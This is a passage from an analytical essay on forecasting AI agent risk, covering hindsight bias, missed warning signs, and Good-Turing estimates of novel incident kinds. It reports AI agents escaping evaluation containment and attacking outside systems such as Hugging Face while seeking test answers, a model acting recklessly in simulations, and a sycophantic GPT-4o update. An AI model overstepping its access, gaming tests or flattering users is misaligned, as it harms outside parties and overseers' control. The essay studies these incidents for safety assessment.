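People had imagined all of these dangers beforehand, which suggests that developers could prevent much harm by acting on the risks they have already written down. But this sorting favors the lists, because someone who knows what happened can usually find a heading for it, and "recklessness" would cover almost any accident with an AI agent. Baruch Fischhoff, who led the experiment with the car's fault tree, showed in 1975 that knowing the outcome of an event makes people think it was more predictable. A stricter test would be to give the earlier lists to experts who haven't heard of the incidents and ask them which events they would expect, and where.

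Hindsight also affects judgements about warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) puts the missed signals in its headline, and OpenAI accepts that some could have triggered an earlier response. Whether the staff on duty made a poor decision on 27 June depends on how many similar alerts had not been followed by a serious break-in. If 200 such alerts arrive in a year and one precedes a serious break-in, each alert alone indicates a 0.5% chance of one. This defence applies less to the evidence of 5 July, because responders had by then confirmed that agents controlled an internal service.

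Mowshowitz argues that a developer's success against eight listed dangers is reassuring only if those eight work like a held-out test, made up of examples that nobody had in mind when designing the safeguards. Real incidents come closer to such a test than listed pathways do, because the developer did not choose them. However, they are a biased sample, since an attack that a safeguard stops rarely becomes a public incident, so they show that safeguards can fail in unplanned situations but not how often.

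Four cases are also too few to support a percentage. Even in a random sample of four, finding one incident that involved an unlisted route would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 1% to about 80%. These four are not a random sample, because they all come from two companies that chose to publish detailed accounts. A company with worse failures and no public account would not appear in the table.

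### The twelve-month assumption

In December 2025, Murray and colleagues expected novel scenarios to make up a fairly small part of the risk over the next twelve months, and they modelled only attacks that people decide to commit. Those twelve months are now over, and the Claude and Hugging Face cases all involved AI agents that attacked outside systems nobody had told them to attack.

These cases count against any belief that AI agents would not act as attackers so soon. But the assumption was about the size of the risk, which depends on both how often such attacks happen and how much damage they do.

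The cases look rare. The three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July involved six runs out of roughly 141,000 in which it thought the model could have reached the internet, or about 1 in 23,500. Meanwhile, people kept using AI for familiar crimes. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyber operations, scams and influence campaigns. It presents case studies rather than a count, so readers cannot use it to calculate the ratio of human attackers to AI ones. The count of AI attackers is probably also too low, because few organisations have searched their records as Anthropic did.

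The known damage was small by the standards of cybercrime. *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, states that nobody stole customer data. Murray and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year. If all the 2026 incidents had cost $100 million (an invented figure that is probably too high), that would be about 0.03% of a $300 billion total.

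Actual losses understate the risk if the incidents were near misses. The agents were looking for answers to test questions, and could have done more harm with the same access if they had been pursuing another goal. Nuclear regulators assess such events by asking how likely the remaining defences were to fail. The six events to consider here are Anthropic's four, the one at the AI Security Institute and the one at Hugging Face. Suppose "fairly small" means less than 10%, and the worst plausible outcome of each event was a $10 billion loss. Whether the novel scenarios' share is fairly small then depends on the total used to calculate it.

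| Total yearly risk | 10% of the total | Average chance of a $10 billion loss needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| All cybercrime, $300 billion | $30 billion | 50% per event |
| Only the damage that AI adds, $15 billion (invented) | $1.5 billion | 2.5% per event |

A 50% chance seems far too high for these events, so the assumption holds if the total is all cybercrime. A 2.5% chance is harder to dismiss. Murray and colleagues wanted to learn how much AI changes the damage, and the second total is closer to that.

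The assumption therefore seems to have held for losses so far, but the evidence on risk is mixed. It would be a poor guide to the next twelve months because the conditions that supported it have changed. Modellers now have a few past cases of AI attackers to start from.

### Lists that grow after harm

Lawmakers and developers often add an entry to a list only after people have suffered the harm. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, banned eight practices, such as social scoring. It did not ban "nudification" apps, which use AI to make fake nude images of real people, although one had attracted worldwide attention in 2019. The Act required people to label many deepfakes, but a label does little for the person depicted. The EU amended the Act in 2026 to ban these apps, and the European Commission announced that December that the ban had begun to apply.

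The drafters almost certainly knew about the harm. They had classed it with deepfakes in general and chosen a remedy that didn't suit it, so most of the delay of about seven years came from deciding what to do. Victims suffer during such a delay, and it isn't safe to wait until a catastrophe has happened before adding it to a list.

Developers can react much faster. Within a week of withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. Anthropic has added a misconfigured exercise with no proper solution and is working on tests with thousands of steps, impossible tasks and several agents.

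A scenario added to a list after an incident may fit that incident too closely. Anthropic built simplified simulations of its own Mythos 5 incident and of the attack on Hugging Face, and ran Claude Mythos 5 in both. The model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time in the first simulation and never attacked in the second. A developer that had added only the Hugging Face scenario to its tests would have passed a model that behaved recklessly in a similar situation. The two simulations differ in several ways, including how clearly the rules stated what was forbidden, so the results don't show which difference mattered. They suggest that developers should write several tests for each incident, varying the setting, the instructions and the number of agents.

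### Estimating the chance of a new kind

If lists grow by surprises, the rate of surprises should say something about how many remain. Kaplan and Garrick's calculation for the "other" row ignored this information. A method that I. J. Good published in 1953, and credited to Alan Turing, makes use of it:

chance that the next incident is of an unseen kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ all incidents.

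If a collection has 200 incidents and 30 kinds that appear only once, the estimated chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is 30 ÷ 200, or 15%. The last incident added to the collection was of a new kind only if it is the sole example of its kind, which is true of 30 of the 200. So if the incidents had been added in random order, the last would have been of a new kind 15% of the time. The next incident should be of a new kind about as often, provided that it comes from the same source as the others.

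The answer depends on how people count. The four cases in this section involve seven events: the GPT-4o update, Anthropic's four evaluation incidents, the Hugging Face incident and the filter gap.

| Way of counting | Events | Kinds seen once | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agent attacks are one kind | 7 | 2 | 29% |
| Attacks after a misconfiguration and attacks after a break-out are separate kinds | 7 | 3 | 43% |
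| As in the row above, but Anthropic's four incidents count as one event | 4 | 4 | 100% |

These percentages aren't usable, since seven hand-picked events are far too few. But a large database requires the same choices, including what to count as one event. Anthropic's four incidents involved seven separate runs, one evaluation partner and one type of configuration error, so a careful person could record them as seven events, four or one.

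Selective reporting can make the estimate too high or too low. Journalists and database editors favour novel incidents, so the hundredth voice-cloning fraud may go unrecorded. If 800 further incidents of already common kinds had gone unreported in the example, the estimate would fall from 15% to 3%. Companies may also keep quiet about embarrassing failures that nobody else has had, which would make the estimate too low. The public knows about the filter gap only because Anthropic disclosed it. It caused no known harm, so a database limited to actual harm would not include it.

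The method is weaker still when models change, because the next incident may not come from the same source as the earlier ones. In early 2025 no model could complete the hacking tasks that experts can, so even a complete collection of incidents from that time would have contained few or no attacks by capable AI agents. The estimate would have measured how thoroughly people had explored the failures of older models. Using only recent incidents reduces this problem but leaves the assessor with fewer of them.

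The method's largest weakness for safety decisions is that it counts incidents but ignores how much damage each one does. Suppose the 15% estimate is exactly right, and that incidents of known kinds cost $1 million each while those of unseen kinds cost $1 billion each. The known kinds would then make up 85% of future incidents but less than 1% of the expected damage. A kind of catastrophe that occurs once in 10,000 incidents would have a 98% chance of being absent from a collection of 200, so an assessor could infer almost nothing from its absence.
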